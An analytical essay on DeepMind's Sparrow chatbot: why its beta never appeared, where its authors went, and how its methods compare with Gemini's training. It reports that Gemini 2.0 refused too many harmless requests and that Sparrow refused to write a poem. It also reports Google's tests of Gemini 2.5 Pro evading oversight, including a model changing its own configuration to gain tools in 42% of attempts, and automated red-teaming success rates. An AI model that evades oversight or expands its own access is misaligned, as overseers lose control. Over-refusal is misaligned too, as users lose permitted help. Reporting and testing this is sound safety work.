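
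## Why the Sparrow beta did not appear

Hassabis has often talked about how ChatGPT changed Google's plans, but neither he nor Google seems to have publicly explained what happened to the Sparrow beta. DeepMind may have judged Sparrow too unreliable, or too limited to compete with ChatGPT. Google may have wanted a single public chatbot, needed DeepMind's people and chips for Gemini, or feared for its search business.

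Any explanation has to account for how small a beta Hassabis had proposed. Google had already let small groups try LaMDA under tight limits. A good reason for not opening Sparrow to everyone may not justify withholding it from a few thousand people.

### Mallaby's account

Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (March 2026), is the obvious place to look for an answer. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*.

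The claim that DeepMind "shelved" Sparrow comes from AI Book Review's summary of Mallaby's book, which says early responses to ChatGPT "such as Sparrow and Bard were shelved or off-target". The reviewer gives no date or reason and doesn't attribute the word to Mallaby. The summary is also wrong to call Sparrow a response to ChatGPT, since DeepMind published Sparrow two months before ChatGPT came out. Even if "shelved" is accurate, it doesn't favor any explanation over the others.

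In an interview summarised in Rosa Del Mar's *Race Dynamics And Safety Coordination Failure* (2026), Mallaby said that DeepMind and Anthropic were reluctant to release chatbots because the systems produced toxic and false statements. OpenAI was less reluctant, and its rivals considered the release of ChatGPT opportunistic and unfair. In another interview, summarised by TBPN Digest, Mallaby said that Google had working prototypes in 2022 but feared that invented answers would damage its reputation for reliable information. Hassabis admitted to him that the public tolerated such errors far more than Google had assumed.

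Much of this is Hassabis's side of the story, and he could veto direct quotations, though not Mallaby's use of the information. But it matches what Geoffrey Irving said about Sparrow's flaws in September 2022, before DeepMind had to explain losing to ChatGPT.

Hassabis also hadn't expected much from language models. An extract from the book in UX Magazine, which does not mention Sparrow, gives two reasons. He thought a machine couldn't understand words such as "heavy" without some experience of the physical world, which researchers call the grounding problem ("grounding" here doesn't mean citing sources). He also thought human behaviour was too varied for any collection of text to capture. He now believes he was wrong about both. The roughly fourteen trillion words on the internet turned out to cover most human behaviour, and models pick up some grounding from the people hired to test them.

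DeepMind had used that kind of human feedback to train Sparrow, so its own researchers were working on a method its chief executive had underrated. In February 2023 he told Fulterer that his "research soul was disappointed" by how inelegant the solution was.

These doubts help explain why Sparrow began as a research project with no planned product, but they explain less of what happened in 2023. According to Mallaby, OpenAI's GPT-3 had already made Hassabis reconsider in 2020, and in January 2023 he was interested enough in Sparrow to mention a beta.

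### Whether DeepMind thought Sparrow was unsafe

Safety is the only reason for delay that Hassabis was quoted as giving at the time. This is believable, given how often Sparrow broke its rules when people tried to make it do so. But DeepMind had published those failures four months before he talked about a beta. If safety later stopped the beta, DeepMind must have found a new problem or become stricter, and there is no public sign of either.

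A cautious laboratory might also be expected to try a private beta, because invited users can find faults before the public does. Hassabis's views on testing before release have shifted. In March 2023 he told Axios that developers should use the scientific method to understand their systems before releasing them. Someone who held that view strictly could have kept Sparrow in the laboratory for years. Three years later, he told Cleo Abram, host of the interview series Huge Conversations, that nobody can fully understand a system until it has been "stress-tested by millions of people", however good the in-house testing.

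Safety is a weaker explanation for the later months of 2023. Google released Bard in March over the objections of some of its own testers, and from April Hassabis was in charge of preparing Gemini for use throughout Google's products. DeepMind may have applied a higher standard than Google while it was a separate company, but it merged with Google Brain less than four months after the Time profile.

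### Whether Sparrow was as good as ChatGPT

Hassabis has since said that DeepMind was not behind. In the Abram interview, he said that the leading laboratories had "fairly equivalent systems at the time", according to The Times of India's *Google AI CEO Demis Hassabi on how ChatGPT 'launch' in November 2022*. Dubach's *Do Not Disturb My Circles* quotes the same phrase. A transcript of the interview has only a looser remark, that DeepMind was "playing around with that, as were the other leading labs", so the exact wording is uncertain. Hassabis had already made a similar point in July 2023, when he told Patel that DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all had large language models of "roughly the same capabilities", and that the public's appetite for them had surprised him.

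He told Abram that the laboratories had misjudged that appetite because people who build a system are so aware of its flaws that they don't realise others will still find it useful for tasks such as summarising or brainstorming.

He has also said he would have preferred to wait. He told the Guardian in August 2025 that "we would have left it in the lab for longer" and done more work like AlphaFold. He stood by this when Abram read it back to him. Ideally, he said, the best scientists would have worked together on general AI, as physicists do at CERN, and made sure they understood each step, even if that took one or two decades longer. Meanwhile, specialised systems could have produced new medicines and materials. He also saw advantages in what happened instead, including faster progress and giving the public a chance to get used to AI gradually.

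Hassabis has some interest in claiming that Sparrow was as good as ChatGPT, because he can then present holding it back as a principled choice. If Sparrow was clearly worse, DeepMind had less to release. His claim therefore needs outside evidence.

There seems to be no public test of Sparrow against ChatGPT. DeepMind wrote its paper before ChatGPT existed, and outsiders could not test the two later because they had no access to Sparrow. The Algorithmic Bridge compared them in early 2023 using published descriptions, and concluded that "all else being equal" Sparrow would "theoretically" be the better source of information because it could look things up. That reasoning is fair, but the two chatbots also differed in other ways.

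Hassabis's claim is easier to accept for the underlying language models than for the finished chatbots. Sparrow's training had narrowed it towards factual questions, and it had refused to write a short poem. In the interview with Patel, Hassabis gave writing a poem as an example of what had made chatbots striking to ordinary people, and Patel gave emails and screenplays. The refusal suggests that Sparrow was a poor substitute for ChatGPT at some of the things people most enjoyed, though a single refusal doesn't prove that it would have failed at all such tasks.

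A fair comparison would need separate scores for factual questions, open-ended requests and resistance to abuse. In early 2023 Sparrow might well have scored higher on factual questions and lower on open-ended requests. Nobody outside the two companies can say much about resistance to abuse, because a chatbot that refuses more requests also has fewer chances to do harm.

Sparrow's need for human labelling was less of a handicap. OpenAI also relied on human labelling, with good results. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 (tianpan.co, 2026, summarising Mallaby's book). But Sparrow also needed ratings and adversarial conversations for each new rule, and a public chatbot would have required many more rules. DeepMind could presumably have broadened Sparrow's training, but only by giving it more staff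 and time when Google was looking for people to work on other models.

### Fear for the search business

A less flattering explanation is that Google held back its chatbots to protect search advertising. The conflict of interest was real, and the Washington Post reported that Google employees saw this motive. That report is better evidence than tianpan.co, which lists fear for search advertising among the reasons Google kept its language models from consumers but gives no evidence for it, and in places guesses at what Mallaby wrote.

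Hassabis denied in March 2023 that this fear was the reason. He was more open about the conflict in February 2026, in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma*. When the interviewer suggested that success in AI could threaten Google's search business, Hassabis agreed that it was "a classic innovator's dilemma", in which a successful company hesitates to offer a new product because it would take customers from the old one. He said Google had handled it fairly well, and added that "if we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will".

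This doesn't contradict his denial, since a company can face a dilemma without basing every launch decision on it. But acting responsibly is hard to separate from protecting the search business. People use Google Search because they trust the results, so a chatbot that made things up under Google's name could cost the company money as well as mislead users. An executive could sincerely call a delay responsible while also using it to protect search.

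The timing counts against this explanation in Sparrow's case. Fear of losing searches could help explain why Google moved so slowly before ChatGPT. But in 2023 Google opened Bard to the public, and by July it was putting AI-generated answers into its search engine. By comparison, a private test of Sparrow would have taken almost no searches away from Google.

Sparrow's cited answers made it more like a search engine than Bard, which Google was careful to present as separate from search. Google may have preferred to keep cited answers for its own search page. That would have made commercial sense, but no known document or witness supports this explanation.

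### Bard, Gemini and the point of a beta

Google was already backing LaMDA by the time the press was writing about Sparrow. On 24 January 2023, 12 days after the Time profile, Sergey Brin requested access to LaMDA's code, according to tianpan.co, which describes this as his first hands-on coding at Google in years. Google announced Bard two weeks later.

Two Alphabet companies could have tested separate chatbots, and on 2 March Axios still expected a wider release of Sparrow. The merger in April made that release much less likely. Hassabis told Patel that the new laboratory had to choose its projects carefully and "maybe deduplicate some efforts". He didn't name Sparrow, but a second general chatbot would have been an obvious thing to cut.

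A small test would also have been less useful by then. "Once ChatGPT had been embraced by consumers, the incentives for gradualism crumbled," Mallaby writes, in a passage quoted in a LessWrong review of the book. A gradual step like a private beta would have put DeepMind ahead of most of its competitors in September 2022, but by the spring of 2023 anyone could use ChatGPT, and Google was already learning from Bard's users.

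Gemini also competed for resources. But the shortage of computing power explains the merger better than it explains the missing beta, because DeepMind had already trained Sparrow and would have needed computing power only to run it.

A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests that the beta would have needed little computing power compared with training a model. Suppose 1,000 testers each sent Sparrow 20 messages a day for 90 days, for a total of 1.8 million replies. Sparrow's eight drafts and its rule checks require extra processing, so a generous estimate is 100,000 tokens per reply, or 180 billion in total. Running a model takes about a third as much computation per token as training it, so this equals training on 60 billion tokens. DeepMind had trained Chinchilla, the model inside Sparrow, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The whole beta would therefore have used about 4% as much computation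 as training Chinchilla, and a far smaller share of what Google was planning for Gemini.

Staff were probably the tighter limit. A beta needs people to maintain the service, read complaints and fix failures, and Gemini needed the people with experience training chatbots. TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen* summarises an interview in which Hassabis listed Sparrow among several lines of research that DeepMind pursued in parallel before moving resources to the approach that worked as models grew. This seems to be the closest he has come to explaining Sparrow's end, but the summary is second-hand, and the question was about 2017 and 2018, years before Sparrow existed.

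More broadly, Mallaby attributes Google's troubles with language models to the company being too large, too divided and too averse to risk, yet also too eager to get to market. A review in the newsletter Millicosm objects that this is too simple an account of a company that invented the Transformer and designed its own AI chips. The objection is fair, but Mallaby's description fits the first months of 2023 rather well, when one part of Alphabet was rushing to release Bard while another was still considering a private test of Sparrow.

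### What would settle the question

Most of these explanations can be true together. DeepMind kept Sparrow in the laboratory in 2022 out of caution and modest expectations. After ChatGPT's release, Google backed the chatbot its own staff already knew, and DeepMind's researchers then had more important work to do on Gemini. Sparrow's narrow training made it a weaker candidate at each point. On the available evidence, the beta most likely never appeared because Bard and Gemini left it with little purpose. This conclusion rests mostly on timing, though, and a decision to withhold it on safety grounds in February or March 2023 would look the same from outside.

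The explanations differ on whether DeepMind would have released the beta if Google had not had Bard or Gemini. If safety was decisive, DeepMind would still have withheld it. Internal records could show which explanation is right.

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| A safety review of the proposed beta | Whether Sparrow failed a requirement, and which one |
| Messages between DeepMind's and Google's leaders, January to April 2023 | Whether Google asked DeepMind to leave public chatbots to Bard |
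| Staffing plans for Sparrow and Gemini | Whether people left Sparrow before or after DeepMind gave up the beta |
| Internal tests against ChatGPT | Whether DeepMind thought Sparrow could compete |
| Google's forecasts of lost searches | Whether anyone counted a cited-answer chatbot as a threat to revenue |

Even the date of the decision would help explain it. A decision before 6 February could not have been a reaction to Bard's public reception, and one after 20 April would point to the merger. Jeff Dean's memo proposing a single model is the record most likely to become public, and he has suggested that Google release it. The memo may not mention Sparrow, but it could show when Google's leaders began to see DeepMind's separate language projects as a waste of resources.

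## What Sparrow's authors did next

Google may have wanted Sparrow's researchers for Gemini more than it wanted a Sparrow beta. Based on the contributors named in Gemini's technical reports, about two-thirds of Sparrow's 34 authors seem to have worked on the first version of Gemini. But Amelia Glaese, the Sparrow paper's first-named author, and Geoffrey Irving, who led the team behind it, had left Google by the end of 2024.

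### How many worked on Gemini

Google published its report on Gemini 1.0, *Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models*, in December 2023 and revised it after renaming Bard. The revised version credits many hundreds of people. They include 23 of the 34 people listed on the Sparrow paper by Glaese and colleagues, based on a comparison by hand that ignored accents and counted "Nick" Fernando as Nicholas. The matches are more certain than the absences, because it is easy to miss a name in a list this long.

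| Role in Gemini 1.0 | Google's definition | Sparrow authors | Also listed for Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program lead | Responsible for organising the project | Demis Hassabis, Koray Kavukcuoglu | Both |
| Lead | Responsible for a sub-team throughout | Amelia Glaese | None |
| Core contributor | Significant impact throughout | Martin Chadwick, Charlie Chen, Ramona Comanescu, Nick Fernando, Lisa Anne Hendricks, Maribeth Rauh, Phoebe Thacker, Maja Trębacz, Boxi Wu, Fan Yang | Chadwick, Chen, Comanescu, Fernando, Hendricks, Yang |
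| Contributor | Partially involved | John Aslanides, Vlad Firoiu, Doug Fritz, Rory Greig, Geoffrey Irving, William Isaac, John Mellor, Jaume Sanchez Elias, Jonathan Uesato, Laura Weidinger | Aslanides, Fritz, Sanchez Elias |

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a later version, lists more than 3,000 contributors in random order and without roles. Thirteen of the names match those on the Sparrow paper. Eleven of these people are also listed in the Gemini 1.0 report, and the other two are Po-Sen Huang and Richard Green.

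Some matches may be different people with the same name. The Gemini 1.0 list has three entries for Fan Yang, and Charlie Chen and Richard Green are common names too. Without these three names, the counts fall to 21 for Gemini 1.0 and 10 for Gemini 2.5.

### Which jobs they had

Glaese is the only Sparrow author whose title in the Gemini 1.0 report names a technical speciality. She led "Human Data", which usually means the examples and judgements people provide to train and test a model. Sparrow relied on such judgements. Google did not describe her duties, but her role is the closest known link between the two projects' staff.

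People who had not worked on Sparrow led the other areas closest to its subject. Slav Petrov led post-training as a whole, and Jilin Chen led safety. Ioannis Antonoglou and Julian Schrittwieser led reinforcement learning techniques, while Emily Pitler and Timothy Lillicrap led tool use. The Gemini app had its own safety and factuality leads, who were not Sparrow authors either.

LaMDA's staff had a larger role in the app than Sparrow's. Heng-Tze Cheng, a LaMDA author, co-led the app's research. Nine of the LaMDA paper's first ten authors also appear in the *Gemini 2.5* list, including Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, even though they left in 2021. Of Sparrow's first ten, only Aslanides and Chadwick do. The comparison is rough because author order means different things on different papers, but the difference is large.

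### What a match can prove

A match shows that someone probably did some work on Gemini, but not what the work was, let alone that Gemini used Sparrow's rules or training data. Ten of the 23 were only partially involved, by Google's definition. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu ran the laboratory and would have been on the list whether or not anyone used Sparrow's methods.

The lists also don't show who still worked at Google. By November 2023, Arthur Mensch, who co-wrote the Chinchilla study, had left DeepMind and co-founded a competitor, Mistral AI (Smith, 2023, *Why top AI talent is leaving Google’s DeepMind*). Google listed him as a core contributor to Gemini 1.0 anyway.

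A name's absence from a list is just as hard to interpret. Google thanked Susannah Young, another Sparrow author, in the Gemini 1.0 report but did not list her as a contributor. Rory Greig does not seem to be in the Gemini 2.5 list, but Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its approach to AI safety lists an "R. Greig" as an author.

The Chinchilla study is a useful comparison because it was about the same language model as the Sparrow paper and DeepMind published both in the same year.

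| DeepMind paper | Authors | Matches in Gemini 1.0 | Matches in Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 34 | 23 (68%) | 13 (38%) |
| Chinchilla | 22 | 14 (64%) | 12 (55%) |

Sparrow's authors joined Gemini at about the same rate as Chinchilla's, so the 23 matches don't suggest that Google sought out the Sparrow group in particular. Google was bringing most of DeepMind's language-model researchers into one project. By 2025 Sparrow's share had fallen further than Chinchilla's, but the groups are so small that a few departures or missed names could explain much of the gap.

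Many of these people would have been useful for Gemini even if DeepMind had never built Sparrow. Exactly half of Sparrow's authors had also co-written the Gopher paper. Their experience of training and testing large models explains their place on the list at least as well as their work on Sparrow does.

### Where the leading authors went

Glaese, Nat McAleese, Trębacz and Aslanides shared first authorship of the Sparrow paper. Irving was its last-named author and a corresponding author. At least three of these five left for other organisations after working on Gemini.

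Glaese, who also publishes as Mia Glaese, had moved to OpenAI by 2024. That year she was an author of the company's announcement of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems for testing AI. She also co-wrote the paper on SimpleQA, which tests whether a model can answer short factual questions from memory. Glaese had been Gemini's head of human data before she helped OpenAI build these tests, and Google included both in its evaluation of Gemini in *Gemini 2.5*. Her role at OpenAI is close to her work at DeepMind. Buteau, in a profile of Glaese, describes her as a vice president of research whose teams cover alignment, human data and evaluations.

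Trębacz, a former senior research engineer at DeepMind, also moved to OpenAI and is now on its safety team, according to a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The profile gives no date for the move. Trębacz's work there includes automatic review of coding agents and "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise AI on tasks too hard or too numerous for them to check alone. DeepMind had built Sparrow partly to learn how to supervise AI in this way.

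Aslanides is the only one of the four joint first authors in both Gemini lists. McAleese is in neither, which could mean a new employer or just a different project.

Irving's move is the best documented. In February 2024 the British government named him research director of its AI Safety Institute, which it had founded three months earlier, according to UKTN (2024). In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that this was his first government job in ten years of working on AI. One of his reasons for joining was that coordination is "important and under-resourced". He became chief scientist of the institute, which changed its name to the AI Security Institute in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, he has since co-founded Resolution, a research organisation working to keep superintelligent AI aligned with what people want.

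Other Sparrow authors stayed in safety research. Laura Weidinger was the first author of a 2024 paper on evaluating the safety of advanced AI models, and an "S. Young", presumably Susannah Young, was a co-author. Google cited the paper in its Gemini 2.5 report, although neither Weidinger nor Young seems to be among the contributors to Gemini 2.5.

None of this shows that the merger drove anyone away. Smith found that 16 former DeepMind employees had started companies in the year to November 2023, up from seven the year before, and quoted former staff who worried about the future of basic research. Sid Jayakumar, who had spent seven years at DeepMind, said the new focus on products had left morale low among some researchers, although he thought the change was right. But Smith named no Sparrow author, and Sparrow's researchers were already working on the kind of system Google wanted to sell,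 so they had less reason than most to fear that their subject would lose its funding. They also had skills that competing laboratories needed.

### The Scalable Alignment Team

DeepMind's technical safety group had two sub-teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment, which recruited together. The Alignment Team studied how to prevent an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. Irving's Scalable Alignment Team worked on getting AI to do what people want even when people find it hard to say what that is, or to notice that something has gone wrong. Irving was responsible for both long-term safety and the safety of existing language models, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*.

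The team's methods were largely the same as Sparrow's. DeepMind's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Machine Learning, Scalable Alignment* listed learning from human preferences, citing evidence, and red teaming (adversarial probing). It also listed debate, which the Sparrow researchers had proposed as future work. In debate, AI systems argue for and against an answer to help a person judge it. DeepMind told applicants that the uncertainties in this research "are about humans, not just ML".

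Google DeepMind now recruits under a broader name, "AGI Safety and Alignment". It used that name in an advertisement for research engineers on a job board run by Effective Altruism, a charitable movement with a strong interest in AI risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The engineers would study alignment methods and failures, build tools for controlling AI and inspecting its inner workings, and help product teams use the results. Rohin Shah leads the team, according to *AGI Safety & Alignment Team Lead*, a profile published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

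Managers may have merged Irving's team into a larger one, renamed it or broken it up, and the new name isn't enough to tell which. Bylines on the laboratory's safety papers are a better guide to how much the team's membership changed. Shah and 29 others wrote the 2025 paper on Google DeepMind's approach to safety, and only Greig's name matches that of a Sparrow author. Irving's departure alone would not have produced so little overlap. However, the paper was not specifically about human feedback, so former members of his team may have been working elsewhere in the laboratory.

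Shah's colleagues work on Gemini, but the best-documented part of that work differs from what Sparrow's researchers did. Shah co-wrote a set of tests that Google used to check whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could evade human oversight. None of the nine people who wrote the paper describing the tests is a Sparrow author. Eleven of the tests measured whether the model understood and could exploit its own situation, and it never succeeded on eight of them. Its best result was on a test that required it to change its own configuration to get access to more tools, which it did in 42% of 50 attempts.

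By 2025 Gemini's training routinely used human preferences, so a safety team had less need to develop the basic technique and more reason to study models that might deceive the people judging them. That could explain the shift from training models with human judgements to testing them for evasion, even if nobody decided to abandon the older work.

### Whether Google absorbed the team

Most of Sparrow's individual authors went on to work on Gemini. Besides Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu, at least 19 appear in the Gemini 1.0 list, not counting two doubtful names.

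Sparrow's authors were probably never a single unit. DeepMind treated its Ethics and Society group as separate from Scalable Alignment in a job advertisement, and ten of Sparrow's authors had worked together on a 2021 study of the ethical and social risks of language models. The 23 who worked on Gemini had different levels of involvement, and only Glaese is known to have led a technical sub-team. Irving left less than ten months after Google announced the merger, and Glaese had joined OpenAI by the end of that year.

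These departures matter less for Gemini 1.0 than for later versions. Glaese was in charge of human data while Google was building it, when her experience with Sparrow would have been most useful. Any rater instructions, software and data that she and her colleagues produced would normally have stayed with Google when they left. Google would have found it harder to keep their knowledge of why they had made particular choices and what had already failed.

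## Which of Sparrow's methods appear in Gemini's published training

Sparrow's researchers may have left instructions, software and data behind at Google, but Google has published little about Gemini that mentions Sparrow. In the Gemini 1.0 report, Google cites the Sparrow paper for a way of testing social bias, not for any part of Gemini's training. In the *Gemini 2.5* report, it cites neither Sparrow nor GopherCite. Most of Sparrow's components still have some counterpart in Gemini, one of them quite close.

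Several laboratories were building similar chatbots in 2022, so a resemblance between Sparrow and Gemini is weak evidence of a link. The table rates each link. "Documented" means Google credits Sparrow for the component. "Plausible" means the resemblance is fairly specific, or Google credits related work by Sparrow's researchers, but the component could have come from another source. "Unsupported" means no published evidence links the component to Sparrow rather than to other systems. Google could still have used Sparrow's work without mentioning it.

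| Sparrow's component | Gemini 1.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Link to Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | Reward model trained on human ratings | "Data Reward Model" trained on human comparisons | Unsupported |
| Separate rule model | None described | "Critic" that grades replies against written rubrics | Unsupported for 1.0, plausible for 2.5 |
| Written rules | Google's content policies | Six content policies and two aims for helpfulness | Unsupported |
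| Adversarial probing | Staff, outside testers and automated attacks | Mainly automated attackers and judges | Plausible |
| Reranking | App uses "ranking", without details | None described for ordinary answers | Unsupported |
| Search with quoted evidence | Search as a tool; GopherCite cited as an example of a citation task | Search built into training, answers "with sources" | Plausible |
| Tests of social bias | Sparrow's set-up, with a citation | Different tests | Documented for 1.0 |

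Google's model cards, which are short summaries for users and developers, add little on this question, so the two technical reports are the main evidence. Google DeepMind's card for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro covers the post-training data in one sentence, which mentions human preferences and tool use. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promises more information about training data than earlier cards gave. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for safety policies and the approach to evaluation.

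### Gemini 1.0's post-training, step by step

Google describes four steps in the Gemini 1.0 report.

1. Collect prompts. Google gathered requests that represented real uses, including single questions and longer conversations. Some came from contractors and licensed sources, and models wrote others.
2. Fine-tune on demonstrations. Experts wrote good replies, or a model wrote them and people sometimes reviewed or revised them. Google trained Gemini to imitate the results.
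3. Train a reward model, which does the same job as Sparrow's preference model. People compared candidate replies or rated single ones for qualities such as creativity, safety and factual accuracy.
4. Apply reinforcement learning. Gemini learned to write replies that the reward model scored highly. As it improved, Google collected new ratings and updated the reward model too.

This is ordinary RLHF, and Sparrow's training followed much the same cycle. Google cites several papers for the demonstrations, including OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. For the reinforcement learning, it cites Anthropic's April 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant.

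Google began safety training with a list of about 20 types of harm, such as hate speech and medical advice without a sound basis. It then gathered requests likely to provoke each type. Policy experts and engineers wrote some after seeing the model fail, language models generated others from policy instructions and keywords, and automated attacks found more. People wrote good replies to some of these requests, and Google used a procedure "loosely inspired" by Constitutional AI to produce others.

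Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December 2022, about three months after the Sparrow paper. The method replaces many human judgements about harm with a model's judgements, guided by written principles.

1. A model answers a harmful request.
2. It criticises its answer in the light of one of the principles and rewrites it.
3. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.
4. The model then compares pairs of answers, choosing the one that better fits a principle. Developers train a preference model on these choices and use it for reinforcement learning.

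Anthropic (2023) reported that crowdworkers found an assistant trained with this method more helpful and less harmful than one trained with standard RLHF. It was also less evasive and often explained its refusals.

Google used the wording of its own content policies as the principles. A model revised replies to fit them and chose between several candidates. For example, Google instructed the model not to take sides on elections and other controversial subjects. Google does not mention a separate criticism step and describes the procedure only as a way to make examples for fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, Google collected human preferences on harmful requests and added them to the reward model's training data.

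Google illustrates the effect with a user's request for a credible-looking web page stating that the Earth is flat. An earlier version of Bard wrote the page and added that its map "accurately depicts the flat Earth theory". Gemini explained that science had disproved the idea, suggested reliable sources, and advised the user to label the page clearly if it was satire.

### Preference models and rule models

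The closest match to Sparrow is Gemini 2.5, which Google also trained on two combined signals. A Data Reward Model predicts human preferences, and a Critic grades each reply against written rubrics. Google calls the method "Reinforcement Learning from Human and Critic Feedback".

The Critic is a language model that follows instructions and needs no additional training data, unlike Sparrow's rule model, which learned from human ratings. Google can edit a rubric and test the new version without hiring anyone to relabel old conversations. Google does not publish the rubrics or explain how it weighs the Critic's grades against the preference score.

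An OpenAI experiment helps explain why DeepMind might not have built Sparrow this way in 2022. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) asked models of four sizes to judge simple statements about replies, such as whether a reply contained an apology. The smallest model was right 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the larger ones were right 68%, 75% and 94% of the time. Asking a model to apply a written rule is a good substitute for human ratings only if the model is capable enough, and by 2025 Google had far better models than Chinchilla.

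The order of events counts somewhat against the idea that Sparrow's staff brought the rule model with them. Amelia Glaese led human data for Gemini 1.0, but Google's account of that version describes no separate rule model. It describes adding safety preferences to the general reward model's data, which is closer to the single-model design that Sparrow's researchers had tried to improve on. The Critic appears in the report on Gemini 2.5, published after Glaese and Geoffrey Irving had left. Other Sparrow authors were still contributing, and Google may have left a rule model out of its first report, so the idea is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish it.

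### Written rules

Sparrow's list of rules doesn't seem to have carried over to Gemini. The Gemini 2.5 policies prohibit child sexual abuse and exploitation, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus. Google describes them as its standard framework for generative AI. It also said its Gemini 1.0 policies came from its established approach to product safety.

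Gemini's policies overlap with Sparrow's rules mostly on subjects that any large company would cover, such as hate and harassment. None of Gemini's six policies covers posing as human, the subject on which DeepMind had collected the most rule ratings. Sparrow's rules on professional advice were also stricter. Gemini may give medical advice that agrees with the consensus. For the premium version of the app, Google relied partly on a warning in a privacy notice not to depend on the app's answers as professional advice.

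These differences suit Gemini, which is a different kind of product. Sparrow answered factual questions in a study, and its researchers could accept a refusal if it kept Sparrow from breaking a rule. Google found that the Gemini 2.0 models refused too many harmless requests, so for 2.5 it wrote down two helpfulness aims, which were that the model should refuse only if it cannot help within the policies and should not assume bad intentions.

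Sparrow's researchers found that people applied specific rules more consistently than a general rule against harm. When training Gemini 1.0 itself, however, Google had some success with reasoning in terms of broad policy concepts. It found that this worked better than relying on detailed examples of harm, since new kinds of harmful request kept appearing. Both findings could be right, because a rater needs a question with a clear answer, while a model has to deal with requests that nobody has anticipated.

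To test whether Gemini followed complicated requests, Google listed the separate instructions in each request and had raters check whether the reply followed each one. The premium Gemini app followed 87% of the instructions, but it followed every instruction in only 54% of replies. This is similar to asking raters about Sparrow's rules one at a time, but the instructions came from the prompts rather than from a fixed set of rules. Google does not credit Sparrow for the idea.

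### Adversarial probing

Google had people test the first Gemini models extensively. For the premium app, 164 Google employees in 24 countries submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations. Specialists also played attackers with different levels of skill and found that simple tricks could get early versions to help with requests promoting violence, self-harm or dangerous substances. Google used the findings to improve later models.

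By Gemini 2.5, Google had automated much of this work as a game between models. Some Gemini models play attackers, sending ordinary-looking messages to the model under test, and others judge whether its replies break a policy or are unhelpful. The attackers are rewarded based on the judges' scores, so they learn which approaches work. Policy experts supply some of the judges' guidelines, and Gemini drafts others for people to review. The system can produce thousands of useful examples an hour in each area, so within a day it could match the number of adversarial dialogues in the whole Sparrow project.

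Automated attackers got Gemini 1.5 Pro to produce dangerous content in 43.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 24.3%. These rates can't fairly be compared with Sparrow's 8%, because Gemini's attackers improve through repeated attempts against the model.

Google cites three papers on automated attacks. The Sparrow paper is not among them, but one is a 2022 DeepMind study on using language models to attack other language models, whose authors include Glaese, Nat McAleese, John Aslanides and Irving. The Sparrow team also used a model to write hostile questions. The other two papers date from 2024, and one is by OpenAI researchers, so Google also had newer examples to follow.

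The most distinctive part of Sparrow's approach was to give each attacker a single rule to break, and Google doesn't describe doing this for Gemini. Its tests for Gemini cover policy areas separately, but almost any systematic safety test would do that.

### Reranking

On reranking, or choosing among several drafts, Google says only that the software around the Gemini app's model determines "how to generate responses (filtering, ranking, and streaming)". It doesn't explain what the software ranks or whether a reward model does the ranking, so the phrase could describe something like Sparrow's method or something much simpler.

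Google describes specialised systems more clearly. AlphaCode 2, a programming system based on Gemini 1.0, generated many possible solutions and used a second version of Gemini to pick the most promising. Gemini 2.5's Deep Think mode develops several hypotheses in parallel and critiques them before answering. Both are meant for hard problems in areas such as programming and mathematics, where a better answer may justify the extra computing power needed to produce alternatives. Google does not describe either as a way to choose the reply that best follows safety rules.

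Reranking was also common before Sparrow. LaMDA drafted several replies and removed those that a safety classifier scored badly, as Thoppilan and colleagues reported in January 2022. GopherCite, published two months later, used a preference model to choose its best answer. If the Gemini app ranks replies, the idea could easily have come from Google rather than DeepMind.

### Attribution and declining to answer

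For Gemini 1.0, Google divided factual accuracy into three tasks. When the model answers from memory, it should avoid inventing facts. When it has a source, it should stay faithful to it, a task Google calls attribution. The third task, hedging, is to acknowledge when a question has no answer, perhaps because it rests on a false premise or the source lacks the information.

| Test of Gemini 1.0 Pro | Without special training | After all post-training |
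|---|---|---|
| Factually inaccurate replies | 6.7% | 3.8% |
| Attribution score | 40.2% | 60.0% |
| Correct hedging on unanswerable prompts | 0% | 69.3% |

Human raters checked the first two, and Google used an automatic test for the third. Google said the rate of inaccurate replies had "halved", though it fell by about 43%. These figures are for the developer version and are now mainly of historical interest, but the improvement in hedging is large enough to matter. Sparrow's training had made it more willing to guess when a question had no answer.

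Google cites the GopherCite paper in its definition of attribution, as an example of writing detailed citations for a question and a set of text snippets. GopherCite was part of the work that led to Sparrow, but the citation only identifies a type of task and doesn't indicate that Google used GopherCite's data or training method.

GopherCite declined to answer when its response fell below a minimum preference score, which Menick and colleagues considered a natural way to abstain. Google says Gemini learned to hedge during post-training and mentions no such threshold.

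Later reports use different tests. On SimpleQA, a test of answering from memory that Glaese worked on at OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 24.9% of questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 54.0%. On FACTS Grounding, a Google test of whether answers stay faithful to documents the user supplies, they scored 80.0% and 87.8%. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every competitor in its comparison on both tests. These scores aren't directly comparable to Sparrow's 78%, because the model doesn't find its own source in either test.

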